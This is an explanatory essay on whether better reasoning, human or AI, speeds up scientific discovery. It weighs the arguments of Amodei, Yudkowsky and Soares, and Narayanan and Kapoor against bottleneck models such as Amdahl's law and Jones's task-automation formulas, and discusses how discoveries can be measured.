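# Does smarter reasoning speed up discovery? The evidence and the tests that could decide

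## The claim, its versions, and how discovery is counted

To make a discovery, someone has to pick a question, design an experiment and draw the right conclusion from the result. That person also needs equipment, data, computing power, money and other people's labour, and often has to wait. Economists call all of these inputs. One input is reasoning ability, meaning how well a thinker solves problems, chooses experiments and draws conclusions given the same information, tools and time. The return to reasoning is how much the rate of discovery changes when reasoning ability rises.

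Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on how large that return is. If better reasoning makes research go much faster, machines that reason better than people could bring decades of progress in a few years. If experiments, data and money limit the speed of research, the same machines would spend much of their time waiting. A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits output however much of the other inputs one adds. Most of the dispute is about where the bottlenecks are and whether a good enough reasoner can get round them.

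### The dispute in its own texts

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the question in economists' terms in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). His example was an air force with no aircraft to spare, which would gain little by recruiting extra pilots. He proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, over what period, and which other inputs limit progress once intelligence is plentiful. The economist Benjamin Jones has since expressed that question in formulas.

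Amodei listed five factors that limit how much intelligence can speed up discovery. First, the outside world has its own pace. Cells and animals don't grow faster when the biologist is smarter, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. Second, data may be missing, as in particle physics, where ingenious theorists have proposed many theories but have too little accelerator data to choose among them. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even an enormous increase in computing power extends forecasts only slightly. Fourth, people impose constraints, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials. Fifth, physical laws set absolute limits, such as the minimum energy a computation needs.

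Amodei thought that several of these limits would loosen with time, since intelligence can help to build a bigger accelerator or find a way to learn from cell cultures what used to require live animals. He estimated that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guessed that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He was very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could fit into one, because experiments take time and must be repeated a certain number of times, whoever designs them.

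His reasons are that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and that many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use. He added that the successful projects were often scrappy ones that few people had thought promising. All of this is consistent with a high return to reasoning, but other factors could also explain it. People who make repeated discoveries may have better laboratories as well as better judgement, and a discovery that seems in hindsight to have been possible earlier may have had to wait for a cheap instrument.

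Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, think the limits are weaker than they look. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they begin by accepting the other side's arithmetic. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes and the whole trip to an hour and twelve minutes, which is two and a half times as fast. No vehicle could make the trip more than three times as fast, because the hour in the shop remains.

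They reply that a good reasoner can also shorten the hour in the shop, because thought can partly replace experiments. Sometimes earlier observations already contain the answer. Sometimes a quicker test is just as reliable, or a batch of quick, unreliable tests run in parallel can replace a slow one. A reasoner that can easily do a lot of thinking can run several experiments at once and separate the mixed results afterwards. It can build devices that run experiments faster, or skip the test and build something that works whichever guess turns out to be right. Human engineers already adjust how much they think before testing. Software developers try things and fix what breaks, whereas designers of space probes, for whom a trial is extremely expensive, think for a long time first and then fit as many experiments as they can on the probe.

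Their main example is Einstein. General relativity explained a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, using data that astronomers already had. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that careful thinkers could therefore judge the theory correct before the eclipse photographs of 1919. It also supports this view that Einstein's first calculation of how far the sun bends starlight, in 1911, gave half the right figure, and he corrected it in 1915 through further theoretical work, before any expedition had managed to measure the effect. Still, this is a single case that Yudkowsky and Soares picked because it came out well, from a field where a few precise observations constrain a theory tightly. The example leaves out elegant theories that later failed. How often reasoning can replace a test has to be measured, and the answer probably differs a good deal between gravitation and cell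 biology.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on other grounds. *Could AI slow science?* (2025) separates production, meaning papers, from progress, meaning breakthroughs in understanding such as plate tectonics. The rate at which scientists publish papers rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the production-progress paradox. They take seriously the explanation that scientists have limited attention. When a field produces too many papers to read, scientists fall back on the works that everybody already cites and overlook new ideas. Universities also reward what they can count, so researchers prefer a safe paper to a risky project. If this explanation is right, AI that speeds up the writing of papers would increase production without removing what limits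 progress.

According to this argument, reasoning may be valuable to the person who does it, but the bottleneck comes after the discovery, in the community's capacity to notice, check and absorb results. If so, an experiment on individual laboratories could show a large gain from better reasoning that mostly disappears in science as a whole.

### Three versions of the claim

"Smarter reasoning speeds up discovery" can mean at least three things, and a different observation would refute each of them.

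The weak claim is that raising reasoning ability, with every other input fixed, speeds up discovery at least a little. To refute it, someone would have to give much better reasoners the same tools, data and time as ordinary ones and find no difference across many fields, with enough cases to detect a modest effect. A null result in a field that is waiting for a particle accelerator, for example, would refute the claim only for that field. None of the writers above denies the weak claim in general.

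The strong claim is that better reasoning speeds up discovery a great deal even if other inputs stay fixed. To test it, we need a number for "a great deal". Suppose both sides agree beforehand that it means the discovery rate at least doubles when a typical researcher's judgement is replaced by that of the best in the field. A sound comparison in which the rate rises by 10 per cent would then refute the strong claim but not the weak one. Amodei's tenfold figure for biology goes beyond the strong claim because he imagines an AI that also directs laboratories and invents instruments, so the other inputs improve along with the reasoning.

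The open-ended claim is that better reasoning helps discovery more and more as ability rises, even past the level of the best human researchers. The claim is false if the gains level off, with a large gain from a weak reasoner to a good one, a smaller gain from a good one to an excellent one, and almost none after that. A study that compares only two levels of ability can't detect this pattern, because a straight line fits any two points. Researchers also need tasks on which even the best reasoners have room to improve. Otherwise, the gains may level off only because scores are near the test's maximum.

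François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI's abilities, has conjectured such a levelling-off. In a 2026 essay republished by Asia Times, the economics writer Noah Smith quotes him comparing raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller: past some point the ball is nearly spherical and further work makes little difference. Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who blames a shortage of facts. Sosin thinks a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts more quickly but produces no new ones. Both ideas predict the same plateau, but a further experiment could distinguish them. Supplying more data should restart the gains from better reasoning if a shortage of facts is the cause, but should help an excellent reasoner and a superhuman one about equally if reasoning itself has a ceiling.

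### Better, faster and more numerous thinkers

Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which combines three changes. Each AI reasons better than a Nobel laureate, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and exists in millions of copies. If such a country made discoveries quickly, nobody could tell from that alone which change was responsible.

A faster thinker reaches the same conclusions sooner and then waits for the same experiments, as in the shopping trip. More thinkers can follow many independent lines of research at once, but they help little when each step needs the result of the last. Better thinkers may choose different experiments and need fewer of them. Smith argues that AI could raise productivity a great deal even if Chollet is right, because people can copy it at will and it can handle more data than any human could hold in mind. Those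 benefits would not be returns to reasoning.

Adding people to research can lower the average quality of thinking in it. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, while research's share of the labour force roughly tripled. They had no test scores and inferred ability from pay. People who left research had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people close to entering or leaving the profession are less able than its average member. The main cause in their model is the growth of college education, which drew less able people into the pool that supplies researchers. The estimate depends on the assumption that pay tracks skill at research, but a decline is plausible, so the number of researchers is a poor measure of the amount of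 good reasoning.

### Separating ability from what travels with it

A hypothetical institute has forty laboratories that search for new antibiotics. The director gives every laboratory head a reasoning test and finds that the high scorers' laboratories have discovered twice as many compounds as the rest. Has better reasoning doubled the rate of discovery?

Perhaps the high scorers trained at rich universities, which sharpened their reasoning and also gave them contacts who share rare bacterial samples. Training is then a confounder, because it affects both ability and output and so makes them correlated even if neither causes the other. Perhaps the high scorers also write better grant applications and spend the money on robots. Funding won through ability is a mediator, a step through which ability affects output. The director should always adjust for the confounder. She should compare only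 laboratories with equal funding if she wants the return to reasoning with equipment fixed, but not if she wants the total effect of ability, because that comparison would leave out the part that comes through funding.

Suppose the institute recruits some brilliant researchers, and a backlog at one consulate delays a few of them by a year while ordinary stand-ins fill their posts. This is a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes one input and leaves the others largely alone. Without the stand-ins, the delay would have changed the amount of labour as well as its quality. In a randomised trial, the director would assign the brilliant recruits to laboratories by lot. Chance would then spread training, funding and everything else about evenly between the two groups, including things nobody thought to record.

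An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity divided by the percentage change in another. If a 10 per cent rise in reasoning scores brings 5 per cent more compounds, the elasticity of discovery with respect to reasoning is 0.5. Elasticities are straightforward for money or working hours but harder to interpret for ability, because the same improvement may raise scores by 10 per cent on one test and 30 per cent on another. An elasticity for reasoning therefore means little unless the reader knows the scale used to measure it.

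García, Garriga and Zimmermann (2025), who study the output of researchers, write the general difficulty as a formula:

Y = F(A, X(A, Z), L)

Here Y is research performance, A is ability, X stands for choices such as effort, co-authors and field, Z for other things that influence those choices, and L for luck. A appears twice because ability affects performance both directly and through the choices people make. Since outsiders seldom observe ability directly, a study may attribute success to a choice when it was due to the ability of the people who tend to make that choice.

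Graduates of eight elite doctoral programmes in economics publish far more than other economists. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, a 2026 working paper, uses the rankings that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's admissions committee gave its applicants, which predict later success very well. Adjusting for those rankings shrinks the gap substantially, so part of it reflects the ability of the people the programmes admitted. Yet their graduates still produce 60 to 75 per cent more impact-weighted publications than comparable graduates of other American schools. A study of ability that ignored where people trained would wrongly attribute some of that difference to reasoning.

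### What counts as a discovery

All of this assumes that someone can count discoveries. Papers are the easiest thing to count, but language models have made that count less informative. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints and found that scientists who began using language models to draft manuscripts produced 23.7 to 89.3 per cent more papers, depending on field and background. Scientists can write faster without discovering more. The study also found that complex writing, once a sign of a better paper, now tends to go with a weaker one, so editors have lost a crude but useful way to sort submissions.

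Citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to importance. Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who do not and receive 4.85 times as many citations. Ambitious scientists may have adopted the tools sooner, which could help explain AI users' lead in papers and citations. The same article reports that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied across science by 4.63 per cent and engagement between scientists by 22 per cent.

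A subtler citation measure is based on whether later papers that cite a work also cite that work's own sources. If they do not, the work has presumably displaced its predecessors and counts as disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Park and colleagues found disruptive work makes up a shrinking share of science. But a change in citation habits could produce the same trend, and the measure does not class AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that won its creators a Nobel Prize, as disruptive.

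Expert ratings come closer to what people mean by importance. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and they rated the early and late ones about equally. Because science had grown so much, Narayanan and Kapoor count this as evidence of a slowdown. But ratings are partly a matter of taste and fashion. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) points out that producing a correct new result is not especially hard but producing an important one is, and that researchers judge importance partly by taste and by what is in vogue. Prizes also lag behind discoveries. Of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in 1970, 90 per cent dated from the preceding twenty years; by 2015 the share was 50 per cent. This could mean that great discoveries had become rarer or that committees had become slower to recognise them.

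A list of open problems avoids some of this if experts drew it up before the solver arrived, since a proof is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it. But such lists favour fields whose problems can be stated exactly, and they miss discoveries of new questions. For example, before plate tectonics, geologists explained mountains by the cooling of the Earth, so they would have listed problems about cooling. The problems left on a list also tend to be harder, so solvers may be improving even if the rate of solving stays steady.

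Performance trends, such as the density of computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy, have the advantage of measuring things people care about for their own sake. But they also reflect many factors other than research. Life expectancy depends on diet and sanitation as well as medical discoveries, and chip density depends on how much firms invest in factories.

### Falling output per researcher

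Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, built the best-known argument from performance trends. They start from a simple product:

growth = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers climbs, research productivity must have fallen. The clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By the end of the paper's data, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper also finds declines in other industries, products and firms, and concludes that ideas are getting harder to find.

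The result depends heavily on two definitions. Bloom and his co-authors count a constant percentage gain as constant output. But each doubling adds as many transistors to a chip as all the earlier doublings put together, so output per researcher would soar if it were counted in transistors. Goldschlag and Ozimek, economists writing for the Economic Innovation Group, explain that the "effective number of researchers" is total research spending divided by the average cost of a skilled worker, so money for machines counts as if it had hired people. The 18-fold figure therefore measures growth in the whole research effort, without separating growth in thinking from growth in equipment.

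Other economists accept that research effort has grown faster than the economy but explain it differently. If researchers' average ability fell as far as Ekerdt and Wu estimate, a given number of researchers now does about half as much effective work as in 1960. Even if the same fall happened in chip research, it would account for a factor of about two out of the eighteen. The fall matters more for long-run forecasts. When Ekerdt and Wu separate this temporary dilution of ability from a permanent increase in the difficulty of research, standard models predict a growth rate 1.85 times as high.

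Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measured ideas by patents instead of economic growth. They followed patenting across all US firms for 45 years and found that firms now obtain more patents per unit of research input, but that the average firm's growth, after allowing for its patents, has declined. Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest that this decline may be due to ideas spreading more slowly between firms, demographic change, or large incumbents using regulation to hold off competitors. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms also file them to fend off rivals. Still, research productivity falls if ideas are measured by growth and rises if they are measured by patents, so a forecast about AI that uses either result depends on the choice of measure.

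Neither result measures the return to reasoning. If the problems get harder every decade, better reasoning might be what keeps chip density on its curve, even as output per researcher falls. To measure reasoning's contribution, we would need to know how density would have changed without it.

### Why a test needs a comparison group

A comparison group lets researchers estimate what would have happened without a change. Without one, they can only compare output before and after the change, and output moves for many reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor put the doubling time of the world's published papers at 12 years, which is growth of about 6 per cent a year. Over two years, even a new tool that does nothing will seem to have raised the number of papers by about 12 per cent.

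In the antibiotic institute, suppose that twenty laboratories receive an AI adviser and their yearly finds rise from 10 to 15. In the other twenty, finds rise from 10 to 13 because a cheaper sequencing machine became available to all forty that year. The adviser therefore added 2 compounds, not the 5 that a before-and-after comparison would suggest. Such a comparison can also underestimate the adviser. If the easy compounds had run out, finds might have dropped in both groups, and a useful adviser would have looked like a failure.

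A sound comparison follows the same people over time, because the makeup of a group can also change. *Publish or Perish*, a 2023 study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that the quality of scientists' research declines steadily over their careers. Simply comparing young and old authors can easily miss this decline, because more able authors keep publishing for longer and many of the weaker ones have left the older group.

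In the version of their study that *Science* published in 2025, Kusumegi and colleagues tracked each author's rate of submissions before and after the author first used a language model, and compared the change with that of similar authors who had not adopted one. This accounts for the general rise in publishing and for lasting differences between authors, but not for the timing of adoption. Authors chose when to adopt, and some may have done so because they had a stack of results to write up. The researchers also dated adoption by the first manuscript that bore statistical traces of a language model, which ties the start of the "after" period to a submission. Using a lottery to decide who got the tool, and when, would remove that doubt, but counting papers would still measure production rather than discovery.

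## A model of how bottlenecks limit the gain from better reasoning

In Yudkowsky and Soares's shopping trip, no vehicle could make the errand more than three times as fast, because the hour in the shop remained. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who proposed it in 1967 for programs that run on many processors at once. Let p be the share of the original time that an improvement affects, and N the number of times as fast that share becomes. Then

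speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

For the trip, p is 2/3 and N is 10, which gives a speed-up of 2.5. As N grows, p/N approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 3.

Amdahl's law treats the work as a fixed sequence of tasks, but laboratories can sometimes make do with less of one input if they have plenty of another, and they can move money from a task that has become cheap to one that is slowing them down. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a more general model that allows for both, and used it to work out how much faster research would go if machines became extremely good at some of its tasks.

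### Tasks, machines and money

Jones uses Z for the level of an outcome that someone wants to improve, such as survival with a particular heart condition. Improving Z takes many tasks. To develop a cancer drug, for example, researchers find the mutation that drives the tumour, work out the shape and behaviour of the protein involved, look for a compound that disrupts it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. In the model, people can do every task and machines can do a share γ of them. Machines here include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI.

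The laboratory has a fixed budget and uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would. If a program solves ten problems for a dollar and a mathematician solves two, the program has a cost advantage of 5. Jones averages the machines' productivity over all the tasks they do and calls the result M.

M covers more than reasoning ability, although Jones describes a rise in M as a rise in machine intelligence. He explained in *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, that a machine can be good at a task because it is clever or because it is fast and cheap. His results therefore cover the combined effect of better, faster and cheaper thinking.

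### How strongly the tasks depend on one another

The last ingredient is the substitution parameter θ, which measures how well plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. In Jones's model,

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × [average of r^θ]^(1/θ)

Here r is the amount of a given task that gets done, the average runs over all tasks, and ζ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if past progress makes further progress easier and negative if it makes further progress harder.

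The bracket is a way of averaging. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and the output of one then grows without limit. At θ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, which also grows without limit. At θ = 0 it gives the geometric mean, which also has no limit but grows more slowly: a hundredfold rise in one task raises the result tenfold. At θ = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which never exceeds 2. As Jones put it in his talk, "Bottlenecks kill infinities." Any θ below 0 imposes such a ceiling, and the ceiling gets lower as θ becomes more negative.

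The harmonic mean is equivalent to Amdahl's law because both add up the time each task takes. If a laboratory does r units of a task per day, each unit takes 1/r days, and the harmonic mean is calculated from the sum of these times across the tasks.

Economists often express the same property as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ). At θ = −1, σ is 0.5. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Having a lot of one complement is of limited use without the other.

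An exam has θ = 1 because the marker adds up the correct answers, so an AI that gets 98 per cent right has done almost perfectly. Jones contrasts this with a rocket, where a failure in 2 per cent of the system can destroy the whole thing. He thinks most research is closer to the rocket, and in his examples he usually sets θ to −1, the value an earlier study of research teams suggested for the median field. He adds that tools such as statistical software vastly improved one task without obviously transforming the fields that use them.

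### Perfect machines at the same tasks

Pay makes up about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones assumes that machines account for the remaining third. A small percentage improvement in M speeds up progress by that percentage times the machines' share of spending, so machines that are 1 per cent better speed it up by a third of 1 per cent. The effect weakens as machines improve, because the laboratory spends a shrinking share of its budget on them. At θ = −1, progress would be 1.7 times as fast with machines ten times as good as today's, 2.04 times as fast with machines a hundred times as good, and only 2.25 times as fast with infinitely good machines.

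For infinite improvement, Jones's result comes down to

ceiling = q^(1/θ − 1)

where q is the share of today's spending that goes to tasks that do not improve. With q = 2/3 and θ = −1, the exponent is −2 and the ceiling is (3/2)², or 2.25.

The ceiling of 2.25 is the product of two gains of 1.5. Once the machine tasks take no time, the remaining work takes two-thirds as long as the whole did, so the laboratory goes 1.5 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law with p = 1/3. The machines also stop costing anything, so spending on human tasks can rise from two-thirds of the budget to all of it, which buys 1.5 times as much human work. If the laboratory can't move money between tasks, it gets only the gain from the time saved, and the ceiling falls to 1.5.

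Moving the money would not help in many situations. A funder may have earmarked it for equipment, and cells don't grow faster when the budget goes up. If every laboratory in a specialty tries to hire the same few experts, much of the money will raise their pay and buy little extra work. Jones takes wages as given, on the grounds that research is only about 3 per cent of the economy. That is reasonable for research assistants but less so for people with rare skills, at least until universities have trained more of them. Jones's 2.25 is therefore better seen as a long-run figure. For a laboratory waiting on a biological process, 1.5 may be closer.

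The economist Charles Jones gets the same factor of 1.5 for the economy as a whole. According to *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), he calculates that infinite automation of all cognitive labour, which makes up about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50 per cent if the economy has strong bottlenecks.

The 2.25 figure is generous to AI, because it assumes that telescopes, centrifuges and buildings become infinitely productive too. Suppose instead that AI does half of the machine tasks. It then affects only a sixth of spending, q is 5/6, and the ceiling is 1.44. An increase of that size would still raise productivity growth from 1.8 per cent a year to 2.6 per cent. Jones calculates that 150 years at the higher rate would make people about 50 times as rich as they are today. At the old rate they would be about 15 times as rich.

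### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

The ceiling rises once AI takes over tasks that people do now. Let h be the share of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards. If all the machines, including those that do the newly automated tasks, are infinitely good, the untouched share of spending is q = 2/3 × h. If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, h is 0.75, q is 1/2 and the ceiling is 4. If it takes over 90 per cent, h is 0.1, q is 1/15 and the ceiling is 225.

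Jones worked out the figures 1.44, 2.25, 4 and 225. The other entries below apply the same formula to further cases.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Spending left untouched (q) | Ceiling if money cannot move, θ = −1 | Ceiling if it can, θ = −1 | Ceiling if it can, θ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.7 |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
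| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 | 225 | 3,375 |
| Half of the machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 4.3 | 18 | 79 |

The ceiling of 225 depends heavily on how much of the laboratory equipment AI can improve. If half of the spending on machines goes to things that AI can't improve, such as particle accelerators, the ceiling drops to 18, even though AI still does 90 per cent of what people used to do.

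In this model, it matters more how many tasks machines can do than how well they do them, because once machines do a few tasks very well, the other tasks limit progress. Suppose machines do half of all research tasks today. If they became infinitely good and took on 25 per cent of the tasks humans do now, progress would be 4 times as fast. If they became only ten times as good but took on 90 per cent of the human tasks, progress would be about 14 times as fast.

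Automating more tasks isn't enough on its own either. If machines took over every human task but were no better at them than today's machines are at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast in the same example. If today's machines were barely worth their cost, there would be no gain.

Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, roughly the change in growth that came with the industrial revolution. At θ = −1, even extremely capable AI would have to take over about half of the tasks humans now do to reach that threshold. If it took over 60 per cent of them, machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as now, and if it took over 80 per cent, about 10 times. Jones applies this to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and finds that, at θ = −1, millions of cheap geniuses will not speed up progress tenfold if computers can't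 do more than half of what human researchers do now.

The first tasks that AI takes over may add even less than the formula implies. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argues that doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. A chemist who runs her own assays may notice something that helps her design the next one, so she might keep running some of them even after a machine could do it. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster changes little, and most of the gain comes from automating the rest.

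Averaging happens a second time, across fields. People's health depends on many organs, and the economy on many industries, so when one field advances much faster than the others, the slower ones soon limit the overall gain. Suppose an outcome depends equally on two fields, combined with θ = −1. If progress becomes 225 times as fast in one and 1.44 times as fast in the other, the outcome improves only about 2.9 times as fast. Jones calls this a double bottleneck. The growth model of Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, which Agrawal and colleagues summarise, illustrates how gradual the gains could be. With bottlenecks in the economy, output is only 4 per cent above its previous path after 20 years of automation and 19 per cent above it after 40.

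### When better reasoning changes the tasks

Yudkowsky and Soares would object that this assumes the hour in the shop is fixed, when a good enough reasoner could skip some experiments and learn more from the rest.

The formula can account for this, and the effects are surprisingly large. Suppose that half of the antibiotic institute's spending goes on growing and testing bacteria, and that AI does everything else perfectly. At θ = −1 the ceiling is 4. If AI also chooses experiments so well that each discovery needs only half as many, each test achieves twice as much and the ceiling doubles to 8. If each discovery needs only a tenth as many, the ceiling is 40. AI does no laboratory work in any of these cases. The ceiling therefore depends on whether better reasoning makes the slow tasks more productive, and holding their productivity fixed assumes that it doesn't.

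The gain also depends on whether AI can speed up the physical work. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) took maximum speed-ups from optimistic scenarios in the literature, about 100 times for cognitive tasks and about 25 times for physical ones, and asked respondents how plausible they were and what might keep real projects from reaching them. By Amdahl's law, a project that spends half its time on each kind of task would go 40 times faster with those speed-ups. If the physical tasks stayed as slow as they are now, it would go only about twice as fast. Evidence on how much AI can speed up laboratory work would therefore be the most useful.

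A more radical version of the objection is that scientists would reorganise their work around the new reasoners. Agrawal and colleagues describe an argument by the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan, who compare AI to electricity in factories. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned the factory floor. Mullainathan and Rambachan think current uses of AI, such as faster literature reviews, are like that first replacement. In a redesigned science, algorithms might search systematically for anomalies that contradict a theory, or invent new measurements. A list of tasks based on today's laboratories would leave out these new kinds of work.

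Jones has a reply to at least part of this. Asked in his talk whether AI could help overcome bottlenecks, he said yes, but added that once people get very good at one thing, something else becomes the bottleneck. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) similarly argues that abundant reasoning changes what is scarce in science. New tools can also create work. In a comment on Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall observed that computers had radically improved key tasks in particle physics, yet people still did a large share of the important ones. Jones could add that where mistakes have serious consequences, someone has to check that the skipped experiment really was unnecessary, and checking may itself require an experiment.

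The reply is strongest for fields like drug development, where regulators require trials no matter how skilled the drug's designer is, and weakest where a computer can check the results. Jones himself expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the tasks consist of thinking. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise expects fields to speed up at different rates, depending on how well they can remove the bottleneck of validating results, and suggests using AI to help. It adds that the cost of computing can limit even theoretical work.

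### Whether θ stays the same

All of these ceilings assume that θ stays the same however large the change. Computing offers a rough check, because the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown about 10^17-fold in fifty years. Jones sees no matching leap in the fields that rely on computers and takes this as a sign of strong bottlenecks, though he admits that their progress is hard to measure. Statistical estimates of θ often come from much smaller changes, which are weak evidence about ceilings. With a third of spending on machines, doubling M makes progress 1.23 times as fast at θ = −1 and 1.26 times as fast at θ = 0, a difference that few studies of research could detect. But if M rises a millionfold, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast at θ = −1 and 100 times as fast at θ = 0.

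Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note about AI development, criticises economic estimates of θ in general because they often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. It puts the estimates between −1.2 and −0.15. If two inputs matter equally and one stays fixed, that range implies a maximum speed-up of about 2 to 100 times. The note adds that the formula with a constant θ is popular mainly because it is mathematically convenient.

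The note also gives reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks than the estimates suggest. The estimates cover only the effect of additional workers, not smarter ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because firms with a sudden surplus of labour eventually find methods that make better use of it. Forethought thinks fast AI could find such methods for AI research in days or weeks. A biology laboratory would probably take longer to reorganise, since it may need new buildings, equipment and safety approvals.

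There may also be several routes to the same result, and researchers need only one of them to work. An institute that wants a new antibiotic can screen soil bacteria, design a molecule from scratch or modify an old drug. If one route needs few slow experiments, an institute with plenty of good reasoning will choose it. This weakens the bottlenecks, but only for the steps that differ between routes. An antibiotic from any of the three routes would still have to pass tests in people.

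### First gains and later ones

The ceilings so far apply to the moment when machines improve. Later gains depend on φ, which measures how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. Jones expects the initial effect to be larger than the long-run effect for outcomes measured by percentage growth, such as income per person or the density of computer chips. This holds whenever φ is below 1, and work by Bloom and his co-authors suggests that φ is below 1 for both the whole economy and chips.

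Suppose an outcome has φ = 0, the research budget is constant, and AI makes progress 2.25 times as fast. The outcome's percentage growth rate immediately rises to 2.25 times its old value. It then declines, because the same absolute gain is a smaller percentage of a larger total, and returns to its old value once the outcome reaches 2.25 times its level when AI arrived. But at any later date, the total improvement since AI arrived is still 2.25 times what it would have been without AI.

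Duplicated work would reduce the figures further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes complementary tasks and ideas that get harder to find, and also assumes that researchers working in parallel partly repeat one another's work, so doubling research output less than doubles progress. If progress rose only with the square root of research output, the ceiling of 225 would fall to 15.

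AI research is a special case because its results improve the researcher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a number, r, for the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1. The paper cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the paper also says there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow progress. Jones's h and θ are meant to measure this, so a high r doesn't show whether his ceilings apply.

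Even with θ below 0, growth doesn't have to level off if h keeps falling. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, mentions a recent model in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

### Insight as the bottleneck

Jones usually puts the bottleneck in experiments and other work that AI can't do. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, puts it in the thinking. He imagines a project as a long series of decisions. Most are routine, and an AI agent can make them from what it already knows. Some are novel, and a person has to say what the right choice is. People also have to check the agent's output, correct its errors and divide the work into pieces it can handle. Liang assumes that the effort for each of these grows with the number of decisions, so

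human effort = (novel share + checking + correcting + dividing) × number of decisions

Better agents reduce the terms in the bracket, but as long as any of them is above zero, a project twice as long takes twice the human effort. Liang acknowledges that this has the same structure as Amdahl's law, with the novel share as the part nobody can speed up. If 10 per cent of scientific labour is insight and 90 per cent is routine, science can go at most ten times as fast. At that speed, a century of biology would take ten years, the slow end of Amodei's estimate.

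In Liang's account, AI runs assays, screens compounds and analyses data, but progress is limited by a chain of insights, each of which depends on the results of the one before. Adding more thinkers doesn't speed up such a chain, but an AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of insights in less than four days. The tenfold ceiling therefore applies only while people supply the insights at human speed. Liang leaves out the time spent waiting for cells, trials and regulators, and says that including it would slow progress further.

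He describes three ways he could be wrong. Automated tests and formal proofs can remove most of the checking. An agent that pursued its own research goals wouldn't need a person to specify them. He thinks his model is most likely to fail because agents will learn during a project, so that the project's later decisions are no longer novel to them. If the share of novel decisions fell in inverse proportion to the time spent, the effort of specifying what is wanted would grow only with the logarithm of the project's length.

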